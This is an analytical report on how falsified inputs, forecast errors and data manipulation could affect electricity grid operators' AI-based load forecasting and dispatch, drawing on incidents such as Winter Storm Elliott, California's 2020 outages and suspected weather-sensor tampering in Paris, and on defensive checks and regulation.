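ERCOT's load forecast uses the actual loads of previous hours and a correction for recent errors, so a forecast that was too low in the morning should gradually rise as actual demand is measured. The operator's options then depend on how much time is left.

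If a possible shortage is four to six hours away, ERCOT's operators contact wind companies whose plans contain large errors and consider whether to override the wind or solar forecast and whether another load model would be more accurate. If a shortage still looks possible one to three hours ahead, they count imports from neighbouring grids and check that their uncertainty margins are reasonable. They then discuss ordering more plants to start or warning the market that reserves are shrinking. By then it is too late to start a plant that needs eight hours. An attack that goes undetected until the last three hours therefore leaves ERCOT with quick-start plants, imports and reserve, which may be enough on a mild day but not during a heat wave.

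ERCOT's procedure for low inertia combines checking with action. The grid needs at least 100 gigawatt-seconds of inertia, the energy stored in its spinning machines. When alarms sound at 120 and 110, operators first verify that the display is accurate and then decide whether more plants should run. At 105 they act immediately, for instance by starting idle quick-start plants.

These alarms would catch an inertia forecast that an attacker had pushed too high, as long as the live display was genuine. Here too the operator might learn of the problem late, but the gap between 120 and 100 gives some time to respond. The alarms would not catch a forecast that is too low, but that error only adds cost.

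### Loss of one element and manual control

ERCOT's operators study network security both a day ahead and in real time. These studies include the N−1 test for the loss of any one line or plant. The day-ahead study depends on forecasts, so if a forecast has been manipulated, a schedule that is safe only for the false load can pass. The real-time study depends mainly on measurements, so it can reveal an overload that the earlier study missed, but by then the operator may have fewer plants available to relieve it.

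The N−1 rule also leaves spare capacity on the lines, but this margin may run out when several elements fail at once. Walter and colleagues describe a 2022 storm in which PJM faced 16 transmission outages and had to consider ten further possible failures. Its tools and procedures were suited to one failure and one overloaded element at a time. PJM ordered a utility to disconnect customers in advance because of the risk of cascading outages. An attacker who waited for such a day would find much of the usual margin already in use.

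Manual control is the last safeguard before a wider blackout. ERCOT's operators have authority to disconnect customers without asking a superior, and they are expected to act without delay. In an emergency, they can ask plants to run outside their normal limits. They do not have to follow the manual's numbered steps in order, and they may skip steps or take others it does not list. This freedom is valuable against an attack, which may not resemble any situation the manual's writers anticipated.

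When operators give an instruction by voice, the recipient repeats it back and the operator confirms it. This catches misheard instructions but not ones based on false data. Manual control is effective against a false forecast because the operator can see measured frequency and load, which a tampered weather feed does not change. A shortage would show up in those measurements even if every forecast was wrong. The operator may still have to shed load, so manual control can keep an attack from causing a collapse but can't always prevent harm.

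Several industry groups want to preserve this human role as AI tools spread. NERC, which writes reliability standards for North American grids, stated in a November 2024 white paper that the human operator should have the final say. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing by a group of control-system suppliers and other specialists, argues that generative AI must not act on its own in high-consequence control systems and that a person, whom it calls a "command broker", should make the final decision.

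The suppliers distinguish generative AI, which can give different answers to the same question, from machine learning, which they consider capable of being deterministic (always giving the same output for the same input). Determinism makes a system easier to test but does not protect it against false data. Almost all the neural networks in the forecasting studies are deterministic once trained, which helps an attacker because an altered input that works in rehearsal will work again.

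The briefing also recommends restricting any AI that affects the balancing of supply and demand. Read literally, this would include the load forecasts that PJM already uses every day. The suppliers probably had direct control in mind, but a forecast that determines which plants are running can matter as much as a command. Human approval of the final schedule is a safeguard only if the approver has other information to compare it with. A later section covers how this review can weaken as automation grows.

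### Correcting prices afterwards

False inputs can also distort prices, and AEMO has a formal way to undo this in the eastern Australian market. AEMO's *Automated procedures for identifying intervals subject to review* (2023) sets out a test that runs after every dispatch interval. It compares each region's price P with the price P′ in the previous interval. If both prices are above $20 per megawatt-hour, the price part of the test is

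|P − P′| / (the smaller of P and P′) > 3

The limit is 4 instead of 3 in Tasmania. If either price is $20 or less, the difference between the prices has to exceed $60, or $80 in Tasmania. Scheduled power flow between regions must also have changed by more than a set amount, such as 500 MW between Victoria and New South Wales. This second condition applies to every region except those with no flow in either interval.

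When an interval fails the test, AEMO announces that the interval's prices are not final. Staff then have 30 minutes to decide whether the calculation contained a "manifestly incorrect input". If it did, AEMO replaces the prices with those from the last interval that was not under review. If staff do not decide in time, the original prices stand.

The procedure suits sudden, obvious faults, such as the incorrect substation measurements examined in AEMO's *Incorrect SCADA Values at Dederang Terminal Station* (2021). Gradual changes can pass. A price can rise from $100 to $390 in one interval and to $1,500 in the next without exceeding the limit either time. A much larger price jump also passes if flows between regions barely change.

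The time limit also helps an attacker. A meter that reads zero is easy to identify in half an hour, but a wind forecast that is 15% too high may look like an ordinary error, and calling it manifestly incorrect would be hard to defend to the companies that lose money from the correction. AEMO takes a different view of timing in Western Australia. In its 2023 draft, it identified no automatic check for the 30 minutes after dispatch that it would not already have run before dispatch.

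The Australian Energy Market Commission records another limit on price correction. Under the original proposal, which it considered after the operator consulted companies in 2004, any value in the dispatch calculation except bids and offers could be an incorrect input. If a false price forecast led a battery owner to submit a bad bid, the bid would count as a genuine input and the owner would bear the loss. Price correction also can't change past dispatch, so it can't restore power lost in a shortage caused by a false input.

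### Rules and guidance on attacks

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and secure. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. The Act does not set a maximum forecast error or perturbation limit, so a provider could not comply just by reporting a low MAPE. These duties apply to the systems relevant here from December 2027.

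Whether a load forecaster is high-risk is less certain. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating electricity supply. The text the EU adopted in 2024 defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. An accompanying explanation gives a narrower description for critical infrastructure, covering systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function.

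An ordinary load forecaster probably does not qualify under the narrower description, because its purpose is to plan supply, which the operator can't do without a forecast. It might qualify under the wider definition, because a forecast that is far too low can lead to load shedding and endanger people who depend on electricity. A learned tool that decides which customers to disconnect to prevent a collapse fits both descriptions much better.

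Under the narrow reading, a learned optimization proxy that chose the output of every plant might fall outside the category because the grid could not run without it, even though it could do more damage than an emergency tool. A European operator planning to use such a model would have good reason to meet the robustness duties even if a lawyer thought they did not apply.

In the United States, ERCOT must follow NERC's standards for protecting critical infrastructure. ERCOT notes that these standards limit its use of cloud computing and that regulators may need to revise some of the definitions in them. The standards protect the computers that run the grid, but an evasion attack may begin at a weather company that connects to those computers only to deliver a file.

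The more specific American guidance is voluntary. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Wills explains in *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants* that the principles are intended to let companies adopt AI without compromising safety, reliability or cybersecurity. The first two are to understand AI and to consider where to use it. A company following them would ask whether a simpler method could do the job before putting a learned model into a control system. For load forecasting, where a regression or the load on a similar past day gives a usable forecast, the company could keep that simpler method as a check even if a neural network was more accurate.

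NERC's newer guidance on large loads concerns AI as a consumer of electricity. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* (2026) describes voluntary advice that a NERC working group published in May 2026 on data centres, cryptocurrency mines and other large customers whose demand can change or drop suddenly. The advice does not concern false data, but such customers make false data harder to recognise. When a single site can change its demand by hundreds of megawatts within minutes, an operator may attribute a forecast error of that size to the site rather than to manipulation.

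## What real forecast failures and data manipulation show

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker misleading a grid operator's forecasting or dispatch model. This is weak evidence that learned dispatch is safe, because operators still use conventional solvers, so attackers have had no live model to target. It is stronger evidence for learned load forecasts, which PJM and ERCOT have relied on for several years.

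How much it counts depends on the chance that someone would recognise an attack and make it public. If that chance is q for each attack, and the attacks are independent, the probability that n attacks all remain unknown is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 90%, two attacks would both remain unknown only 1% of the time. If q is 10%, ten attacks would all remain unknown about 35% of the time. The lack of known attacks is therefore good evidence against repeated attacks that caused large, obvious errors. It is weak evidence against a few small ones, because an operator would have little reason to look for an intruder after a forecast that was 1.5% too low on one evening.

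Even an intrusion into control equipment can be mistaken for a fault. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes an attack on Polish energy sites that CERT Polska, the national response team, first learned of from a low-priority report. The team investigated fully because other attacks had happened at about the same time, and it needed more than three months to work out how the intruders had used a private mobile network to reach a control system. CERT Polska's report recommends that companies report unexplained failures as well as confirmed incidents, which is more than the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity law requires. The attack didn't involve forecasts, and even under this recommendation, companies might not report a forecast error that caused no visible disruption.

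### Winter Storm Elliott

Large unintentional forecast errors can be used to test the simulations, because a grid with too few plants running is short of power whatever caused the error. One of the best-documented examples occurred during Winter Storm Elliott, which brought extreme cold to much of the eastern United States in December 2022.

PJM expected demand to reach almost 127,000 MW on 23 December, according to Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm*. The actual peak was 136,010 MW, so the forecast was about 7% too low. For 24 December, PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) gives a forecast peak of 121,723 MW and an actual peak of 131,113 MW, so the forecast was 9,390 MW (7.2%) too low. Both actual peaks have the demand that PJM's emergency measures removed added back in.

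PJM had trained its load models on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, which contained no cold as severe as this storm's. The temperature also fell unusually fast, and the storm arrived on a holiday weekend, when demand is normally low. Meteorologists had predicted severe cold for these days since 14 December, so the load models were probably a bigger source of error than the weather forecasts. The load models' errors were several times PJM's usual average, even though no one had falsified an input.

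Operators can correct a bad forecast as newer ones arrive, but here the correction came late. In *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance*, Sotkiewicz lists PJM's successive forecasts for 8 a.m. on 24 December. The errors in megawatts are calculated from his percentages.

| Time of forecast on 23 December | Forecast (MW) | Error | Error (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:45 a.m. | 119,745 | −8.62% | −11,300 |
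| 11:45 a.m. | 119,837 | −8.55% | −11,200 |
| 5:45 p.m. | 120,177 | −8.29% | −10,900 |
| 11:45 p.m. | 126,155 | −3.73% | −4,900 |

In the first twelve hours, the forecast rose by only 432 MW. More than half of the error disappeared over the next six hours, but by then the morning peak was only about eight hours away. A plant that needed longer than that to start could not have helped. The simulations that allow no correction are therefore too pessimistic, but an operator can't count on a correction coming in time.

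Generator outages were a larger problem for PJM than its load forecast. FERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) reports that by 8 a.m. on 24 December about 46,000 MW of PJM's generation, more than 24% of the fleet, was on forced outage. At the historical winter average of 4.7%, the figure would have been about 9,000 MW. Plants froze, broke down or ran short of gas, and more than 16,000 MW of the generation PJM had scheduled in the day-ahead market failed to perform.

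Dispatchers also had poor information about these plants. PJM found that owners reported 92% of the forced outages with less than an hour's notice or after they had happened. The dispatch tools rely on data that owners submit, such as each plant's start-up time, so PJM was planning with outdated supply data as well as a wrong demand forecast.

PJM ordered plants to run above their normal limits, which added about 2,800 MW on 24 December, and called on customers in its demand response programmes. The companies that manage those customers had estimated that they could cut about 7,400 MW, but the actual cut was about 2,400 MW. Withholding exports contributed the most. In the hour before 8 a.m., PJM withheld more than 9,000 MWh that its neighbours had arranged to buy. It warned utilities to prepare for a reduction in voltage, which lowers consumption slightly, but did not reduce the voltage or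 disconnect customers.

Some of PJM's neighbours disconnected customers. Duke Energy Carolinas, facing its own plant failures, raised its emergency level as PJM cut exports to it, and later disconnected up to 1,000 MW of demand. The Tennessee Valley Authority disconnected an estimated 3,200 MW at the worst point. Utilities across the region shed more than 5,400 MW at different times, the largest controlled load shedding in the history of the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of the eastern half of the continent. Cutting exports was one of PJM's main protections against its own errors, but it worked partly by leaving less power for others. PJM did keep sending some power to neighbours in difficulty, and it says they would probably have had to disconnect more customers without it.

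### California and Germany

California's operator, CAISO, ordered rotating outages after a much smaller error. Utilities disconnected one group of customers after another during a heat wave on 14 and 15 August 2020. A chart in FERC's *California Heat Events Inquiry Presentation* (2020) compares those days with the forecast the state had used to plan for August.

| | Plan for August (GW) | 14 August (GW) | 15 August (GW) |
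|---|---|---|---|
| Peak load | 44.7 | 46.8 | 45.0 |
| Generation outages | – | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| Load plus outages | – | 52.2 | 51.5 |
| Capacity secured in advance | 51.4 | – | – |

The planning forecast was 2.1 GW too low on 14 August, or 4.5% of the actual peak, and 0.3 GW too low on 15 August, or 0.7%. The state had secured about 15% more capacity than the forecast peak, but after plant outages, the load exceeded the capacity that remained by 0.8 GW on the first day and 0.1 GW on the second.

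This error arose at a different stage from PJM's, when California decided how much capacity to secure for the month. Even a perfect forecast the day before would have come too late to build another power plant. CAISO's *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (2020) describes a combination of factors rather than a single root cause, including planning rules that had not been designed for such extreme heat.

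The final analysis, which CAISO published with two state agencies according to CPUC (2021), also examined how accurately electricity retailers schedule their customers' demand. It recommended that utilities pass on customers' usage data more often to improve this accuracy, as quoted in testimony by UCAN, a consumer group. UCAN argues that late meter data were making some retailers' short-term forecasts worse. Such delays are like the missing-data attack that Xu and Teng simulated, but they are accidental and affect the retailers' demand bids rather than the operator's own forecast. A grid operator could therefore have a sound forecast and still receive bids based on poor data.

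In Germany, the shortage arose in the system that keeps traders' accounts in balance. The German government's *Gefährdung der Versorgungssicherheit durch Engpässe in der Stromerzeugung*, a reply to questions from parliament, says that on 6, 12 and 25 June 2019 the grid operators needed more operating reserve than they held. They had to buy extra power on the market, but enough was available and no blackout followed. On 25 June, generators and flexible customers could still offer 7 GW, and the network was in its normal state.

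*Systembilanzabweichung Juni*, a 2019 analysis of the three days, attributes the imbalances on 6 and 12 June mainly to errors in forecasting wind as a storm front moved quickly across the country. The imbalance on 25 June was also large, although the forecasts had no comparable errors. The analysis found that on all three days market prices probably gave companies too little reason to keep their accounts balanced.

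Each German electricity supplier or trader has a balancing group, an account in which the electricity it delivers must match what its customers use. If it delivers too little, the grid operator's reserve fills the gap and the company pays a charge. Suppose a company is 100 MWh short, the market price is €300 per MWh and the charge turns out to be €100 per MWh. The company saves €20,000 by paying the charge instead of buying the missing electricity. If many companies do this in the same hour, they can exhaust the reserve.

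In April 2020, ten months after the shortages, the German regulator announced its finding that five companies had failed to manage their balancing groups properly (Bundesnetzagentur, 2020). It also ruled that companies may not include energy they do not have in their generation forecasts. Such false entries come from market participants with legitimate access to the system, so protection against outside intruders does not stop them.

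### How the simulated errors compare

In simulations, Chen and colleagues produced average forecast errors of 9% to 13% by falsifying temperatures. PJM's errors during Elliott were slightly smaller, but they were for single peaks in exceptional weather, while the simulated errors are averages over the whole test period. An attack as strong as the simulated one would make an ordinary day's forecast worse than PJM's forecast in a historic storm. An operator would notice within a day or two, so the ten weeks of continuous attacks in the simulation are unrealistic, and a successful attack on one carefully chosen day is a more plausible threat.

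PJM's experience is also strong evidence that simulations without imports, exports and emergency measures overstate how often a large grid would have to shed load after a given forecast error. With the 3% reserve used in the Swiss study, PJM's forecast for 24 December would have led to 125,375 MW of capacity, which is 5,738 MW less than the actual load even if every plant had worked. PJM also lost about 46,000 MW of generation to forced outages, yet it did not disconnect any customers.

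The episode is weaker evidence that PJM would have coped with an attack of the same size, because PJM knew that severe cold was coming. It had warned plant owners and planned extra capacity for its own customers and its neighbours. If an attacker lowered the forecast by 7% on a day that looked mild, PJM would not have taken those precautions. However, fewer plants would probably break down on a mild day, and neighbouring grids would probably have more power to sell.

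Forecast errors tend to be largest in extreme weather, when outages are also common, and an attacker could make them worse. The cold of December 2022 was forecast nine days before it reached PJM, which would have given an attacker enough time to prepare. Lowering PJM's load forecast for 24 December by a further 3% of the actual load would have added about 3,900 MW to the error, more than demand response contributed that morning. PJM might have made up the difference by cutting more exports, leaving its neighbours with less power, or it might have had to disconnect customers.

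A small extra forecast error can matter when a grid is close to its limit. In California on 15 August 2020, load and outages together exceeded the secured capacity by 0.1 GW, about 0.2% of the peak. In those conditions, an attacker would need far less than a 9% error, because a shift small enough to look routine could determine whether an operator calls for extra imports in time. But the attacker would have to predict the margin well, and in California it depended on outages that nobody could have known about in advance.

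### Inflated baselines

The German cases involved false entries, but a company can also profit from misleading data in which every number is genuine. Demand response programmes pay customers for using less electricity than they otherwise would have. Nobody can measure what they would have used, so the programme estimates it from past consumption. The payment is

price × (baseline − actual use)

where the baseline is that estimate. Customers can raise the payment by using less during an event, or by using more beforehand.

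A hypothetical paper mill needs 20 MW. It normally generates 15 MW itself and buys 5 MW from the grid. During the days that set the baseline, it turns its own generator down and buys 15 MW. It then returns to normal operation and claims a reduction of 10 MW. At $100 per megawatt-hour, a four-hour event pays it $4,000, even though it is buying its usual amount from the grid. FERC has brought cases over inflated baselines against two American paper companies, Rumford Paper and Lincoln Paper.

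The meters in this example work correctly, so tests for false readings would miss the scheme. To discover it, an investigator would have to compare the mill's purchases with those of earlier months or with the output of its generator. A load-forecasting model trained on the same readings would also make errors, because it would learn that the mill usually takes 15 MW from the grid. A company can therefore poison a training set without breaking into any computer or intending to affect the model.

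The larger risk to the grid comes in an emergency, when dispatchers expect a reduction in demand that doesn't exist. During Winter Storm Elliott, PJM expected 4,336 MW of demand response on 23 December and received about 1,100 MW. The next day, the gap was about 5,000 MW, more than half the size of the load forecast error. PJM did not accuse anyone of fraud, and some customers may already have been using little power because of the holiday or PJM's public appeal to save electricity. A dispatcher facing a shortage can't tell fraud from these other causes, and the immediate effect is the same.

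### Temperature bets in Paris

In April 2026, France's weather service, Météo-France, filed a police complaint over suspected tampering with its station at Paris-Charles de Gaulle Airport. Polymarket, a website for betting on future events, let users bet on the highest temperature in Paris each day and settled the bets with readings from that one station.

*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that the temperature reading at a French weather station jumped to 22°C at about 7 p.m. on 6 April, after averaging 18°C that afternoon. One Polymarket user won $14,000. The station recorded 22°C again on 15 April, and a user won $20,000. According to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, users bet a total of about $1.4 million on the two days, with more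 than twice the usual amount on each day.

Météo-France's technicians examined the data and inspected the station before it filed a complaint, but in April investigators had not confirmed the cause. Euronews describes a rumour about a hair dryer as unverified. The evidence for tampering is circumstantial but fairly strong, because the readings jumped suddenly on two evenings within nine days and unusual winnings followed both times.

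The data looked suspicious. On 15 April, the temperature fell from an afternoon high of 18.8°C to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Humidity dropped sharply at about the same time. Heating a small volume of air would lower its relative humidity, because warm air can hold more moisture. If the relative humidity was 60% at 16.9°C, heating the same air to 21.9°C would lower it to about 44%. A natural burst of warm, dry air could do the same, but it should also reach other stations nearby. Euronews notes that other sources showed different temperatures on 6 April.

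Outsiders spotted the jumps. Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, reported both to Météo-France. Ruben Hallali, who runs a weather company, noticed the change because his firm certifies insurance policies that pay out when readings at the airport meet set conditions. He and some of the bettors watched the station closely because they had money or business at stake. On 19 April, Polymarket switched its Paris bets to another airport, Le Bourget. This removed the suspect station, but each bet still depended on a single place.

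The suspected gains were small compared with the sums in electricity trading, so even modest profits may be enough of a motive. Nobody needed to understand a neural network, because in Paris, as in the baseline and balancing-group cases, a payment depended directly on a number that someone could influence. Profiting from a false load forecast would take several more steps: an attacker would have to change the forecast, the change would have to move prices, and the attacker would need a trade that gained from it.

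Tampering with one thermometer would also have little effect on a forecast that uses many. A 5°C jump at one of ERCOT's 49 weather stations would move an equally weighted average by only about 0.1°C, and a day-ahead load forecast depends mainly on predicted weather rather than current station readings.

An attacker with access to an operator's weather feed could change all the values at once. Outside observers caught the jumps in Paris, but only the operator would see this altered copy, and it would have to compare the copy with the weather company's original to find the change.

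## Whether AI-run operation widens or narrows the effect of an attack

If AI takes over more of a grid operator's work, staff may look at incoming data less often and miss an altered weather feed. But software can compare every update with other sources, which staff don't have time to do.

The table lists the main ways automation could make an attack more or less damaging. "Measured" means that someone observed the effect in people or working systems, "simulated" means that it appeared in a computer model, and "argued" means that it rests on reasoning alone.

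| Mechanism | Effect on the damage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More outside data in each decision | Widens | Simulated |
| Many operators relying on one weather model or supplier | Widens | Argued |
| Smaller reserve after forecasts improve | Widens | Argued |
| Staff trusting a model that is usually right | Widens | Measured, mostly outside power grids |
| Decisions too fast for review | Widens | Argued |
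| Frequent re-forecasting | Narrows | Measured for ordinary errors, argued for attacks |
| Faster corrective dispatch | Narrows | Speed measured, benefit under attack argued |
| Comparison of independent sources | Narrows | Simulated |
| Detection of inconsistent data | Narrows | Simulated, with mixed results |

### Outside data and shared suppliers

Day-ahead planning already depends on outside weather forecasts, and automation tends to add more outside data feeds. In local networks with many small solar plants and batteries, much of the data comes through equipment makers' cloud services. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, cites a 2025 study that disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in products from three major makers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. Some of the vulnerabilities could let an intruder take over whole fleets of inverters.

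An extra data feed gives an attacker another way in, but it can also expose false data in the others. The outcome depends on whether the software checks its sources against each other or just combines them.

Sharing a supplier creates a different problem, because one break-in can mislead neighbouring grids at the same time. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year. If two neighbouring grids use different suppliers and the break-ins are independent, the chance that both grids receive false data that year is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If they share a supplier, the chance is 2%, or 50 times as high, even though each grid's own chance of receiving false data is still 2%.

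Neighbouring grids often supply the power that covers a forecast error. During Winter Storm Elliott, PJM got through the morning of 24 December largely by withholding exports. If the same false forecast had led PJM's neighbours to start too few plants as well, the region would have had less power to share.

AI weather models could make this kind of dependence more common, because many forecasting companies can cheaply adopt a published model that runs on one computer. An operator could then buy three forecasts that all come from the same model.

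### A safety check that uses the same data

Many designs for AI in grid operation pair an agent that proposes an action with a program that simulates the action and approves or rejects it. Xia tested what happens when both use the same false data. The simulated local network had 26 solar systems whose output the operator was limiting to keep voltages from rising too high. The agent asked to allow more of that output, and the program had to reject any request that would push a voltage above 105% of normal.

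Suppose the true voltage at one point in the network is 104.5% and the release would raise it by one percentage point, to 105.5%. If false solar data lower the estimated voltage to 103.5%, both the agent and the checking program calculate a safe result of 104.5%. The check adds no protection because it starts from the same wrong estimate.

In the experiment, a checking program that used a standard test for inconsistent readings approved 95% of the unsafe requests. Local networks have few overlapping measurements, so the attacker could shift the estimated voltages without creating obvious conflicts between readings.

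Xia's alternative uses voltage readings from customers' meters, which reach the operator by a separate route. It approves a request only if, at each point it checks,

meter reading + predicted rise ≤ voltage limit + tolerance

This check approved 3.1% of the unsafe requests. It rejected 22% of the safe ones, all of them within 1% of the limit. Xia chose requests close to the limit, so an operator would probably see fewer wrong rejections in everyday use.

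How the program used the extra readings mattered as much as whether it had them. The table shows the share of unsafe requests approved when Xia added the meter readings to the general voltage estimate and when Xia kept the same readings for a separate check.

| Attack | Readings added to the estimate | Readings kept for a separate check |
|---|---|---|
| Same attack, equal rate of wrongly rejected safe requests | 32% | 8% |
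| Attack designed to defeat each check | 78% | 20% |

The separate check still let through a fifth of the unsafe requests when the attacker knew how it worked. It also relies on the attacker being unable to alter the meter readings.

These results would be the same if a conventional program or a person had made the requests, because Xia ran every request through every check, whoever proposed it. The danger comes from the shared data, not from AI itself. Using AI would increase the danger if it replaced a person who had other information, such as a phone call from a field crew, and the AI had none.

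### Smaller reserves after forecasts improve

A more accurate forecast can leave a grid with less protection against an attack if the operator cuts reserve to match. For example, an operator might hold reserve equal to three times the typical forecast error. If a new model halves that error and the operator keeps the same rule, the reserve also halves.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 3% (300 MW) | 1.5% (150 MW) |
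| Reserve | 9% (900 MW) | 4.5% (450 MW) |
| Error forced by an attacker | 6% (600 MW) | 6% (600 MW) |
| Reserve left after the attack | 300 MW | −150 MW |

The reserve covers the attack under the old model but falls 150 MW short under the new one, even though the new model is better on every ordinary day. To leave the operator no worse off, the new model would also have to halve the error that an attacker could force, which ordinary accuracy tests don't measure. The German wind model, for instance, was accurate on ordinary days but failed badly under attack.

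The argument applies fully only where forecast error determines the size of the reserve. If the same grid must also be able to replace an 800 MW plant, its reserve would stay at 800 MW instead of falling to 450 MW. It could still cover the 600 MW error, but only 200 MW would remain to replace a plant that failed during the attack. Reserve may also grow for other reasons, such as the uncertainty that new wind and solar plants add.

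Newer methods tie reserve more closely to forecasts. *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves* (Costilla-Enriquez and Ortega-Vazquez, 2026) proposes adjusting reserve to current conditions, using either past forecast errors or probabilistic forecasts, which give a range of outcomes with their likelihoods. This avoids paying for large reserves on calm days but, like ERCOT's uncertainty margins, it could set reserve too low if an attacker made a stormy day look calm.

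*Application-Driven Learning* (2021) describes training the load forecast and the reserve requirement together. It reports that a deliberately biased forecast can give better long-run results than an unbiased one, because shortages and surpluses have different costs. Such a bias could offset part of an attack's effect if it made the operator prepare for more load. However, a single false input could distort both the forecast and the reserve meant to cover its errors.

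AI can also increase reserves. RAND, a US research organisation, describes a model of one very cold week in Europe in which AI adjusted the heating and cooling of commercial and industrial buildings. In the model, energy reserves more than doubled and average costs fell by about 10%. An operator could rely on the extra reserves during an attack only if the attacker had not also manipulated the building controls.

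### Staff who stop checking

Giving operators the final say protects the grid only if they sometimes overrule the model. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

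Automation bias seems weaker among experts. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine tested online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or special knowledge. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none.

Grid dispatchers are trained experts with a strong reason to be careful, so the online experiments probably overstate how readily they would follow wrong advice. But experiments have to include enough wrong advice to measure people's reactions, whereas a dispatcher might see only one manipulated forecast in a career, after years in which trusting the model was the right choice.

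People may be more willing to reject bad advice when they have information that the AI did not consider. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots chose where to divert a flight, and the AI recommended an airport that was running out of capacity. Among the pilots who saw only its recommendations, three ignored them, including the only two who had thought about traffic. The group was very small, but the result fits Xia's finding that a check works best when it uses its own evidence.

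Evidence from control rooms is limited. In one experiment, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) found that participants who paid closer attention to the AI's recommendations also had better awareness of the situation. This correlation does not show that the recommendations improved awareness, because attentive people may have followed both the plant and the advice more closely. It also does not show how participants would react to false advice.

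### Decisions too fast for review

Some grid problems develop faster than people can react. AZoM, a science and engineering news site, reports that data centres can change their electricity demand sharply within tens of milliseconds. Todd Hay, a researcher at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, says that operators need automated tools to handle such changes. Even a controller that issued a new instruction only every four seconds could outpace human review, because it would issue 75 in the five minutes between today's dispatch instructions.

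Controllers that react within milliseconds work from measured frequency, voltage or power, so a false temperature forecast for tomorrow would not affect them. Decisions based on day-ahead forecasts usually leave hours for a person to review the result. Automating the approval would remove that safeguard, even though the decision does not need to be made so quickly.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among medical specialists, notes that some earlier studies found people relied more on automation under time pressure, while others found they relied less. The effect may depend on the task, so these results can't be used to predict what a dispatcher would do during a shortage.

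### Faster forecasts and corrections

Frequent re-forecasting limits how long a single false input can do harm, but it does not help against a poisoned model. To prolong the harm, the attacker has to falsify one data delivery after another, which gives the operator more chances to notice.

The evidence comes from ordinary errors. PJM's slow correction during Winter Storm Elliott showed that more frequent updates help only if they add new and correct information.

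AI may also calculate a corrected dispatch much faster. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, an official at Argonne National Laboratory said in November 2026 that a new AI model of the grid had worked 4,000 times faster in demonstrations than most utilities can today. At that speed, a ten-minute calculation would take 0.15 seconds.

The power plants would not respond faster, though. If the plants already running can raise their combined output by 50 MW a minute, they need 12 minutes to cover a 600 MW shortage. The faster calculation would shorten the correction from 22 minutes to 12. That could prevent load shedding in some cases, but it would make little difference if the only spare plant needed eight hours to start. If the data were still false, the faster program would produce another wrong dispatch.

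Automatic comparison has stronger support because Xia tested it against an attacker. Tests that only look for unusual data have produced less consistent results. In everyday use, for example, the virtual power plant detector would raise many false alarms for each real attack. An automated system could respond to a doubtful alarm with a minor precaution, such as requesting another forecast or holding more reserve for an hour, and leave decisions with larger consequences to staff.

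### RAND's simulations of many AI users

RAND researchers Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when many companies on a grid use AI at once. Their paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapts an existing model in which generators choose how much power to produce and load aggregators choose how much demand to serve. Each player tries to improve its own result, and all of them are penalized if supply and demand do not match.

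The players take turns at random, and communication failures sometimes prevent one from changing its choice. The probability that a player picks action a is

exp(T × u(a)) / [the sum of exp(T × u(b)) over every available action b]

where u is the player's payoff from an action and T determines how strongly the player favours the best one. Players usually choose well but occasionally make a poor choice.

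In the main experiment, AI-enabled players could choose any action, while the others could only make small changes to what they were already doing. Tapia and colleagues made one, three, six, ten or twelve players of each kind AI-enabled, and also tried six AI-enabled players of only one kind. They ran each case 50 times for 1,000 turns and scored the grid's overall benefit, where the best possible score was near zero.

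| Case | Approximate final score |
|---|---|
| One AI-enabled player of each kind | −15,000 |
| Three of each kind | −16,000 |
| All players limited to small changes | −970,000 |
| Runs that settled into the poor outcome | −4,500,000 |

A few AI-enabled players improved the result considerably. As their number grew, more runs reached the poor outcome and did not recover. Tapia and colleagues conclude that the grid did best when AI-enabled players were a minority. The exact turning point is unclear because the paper gives two different numbers of AI-enabled players of each kind, three and six, for the chart with the best balance of speed and stability.

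The formula helps explain the decline. Suppose the good action has a weight of 1 and each bad action has a weight of 0.001. A player with ten bad actions chooses one about 1% of the time, while a player with 200 chooses one about 17% of the time. The wider range also allows larger mistakes. If one generator cuts its output by 200 MW and each of the others can change by only 10 MW per turn, the grid needs 20 helpful turns to recover.

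The result therefore depends on the assumption that AI gives companies more options without making them better at avoiding bad ones. Tapia and colleagues also tested better decision-making, faster decisions and more reliable communications, each on its own, and none caused the slide into the poor outcome. They did not test AI that had both a wider choice of actions and better judgement. Their version of the original model, with no AI users, also slid into that outcome when every player had the full range of actions.

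Nobody in Tapia and colleagues' model attacks the network or falsifies data, and the model can't represent overloaded lines or cascading failures. For future work, they suggest adding a player who tries to sabotage the network, and they caution that other algorithms might behave differently. The study is a working paper, published to invite informal review.

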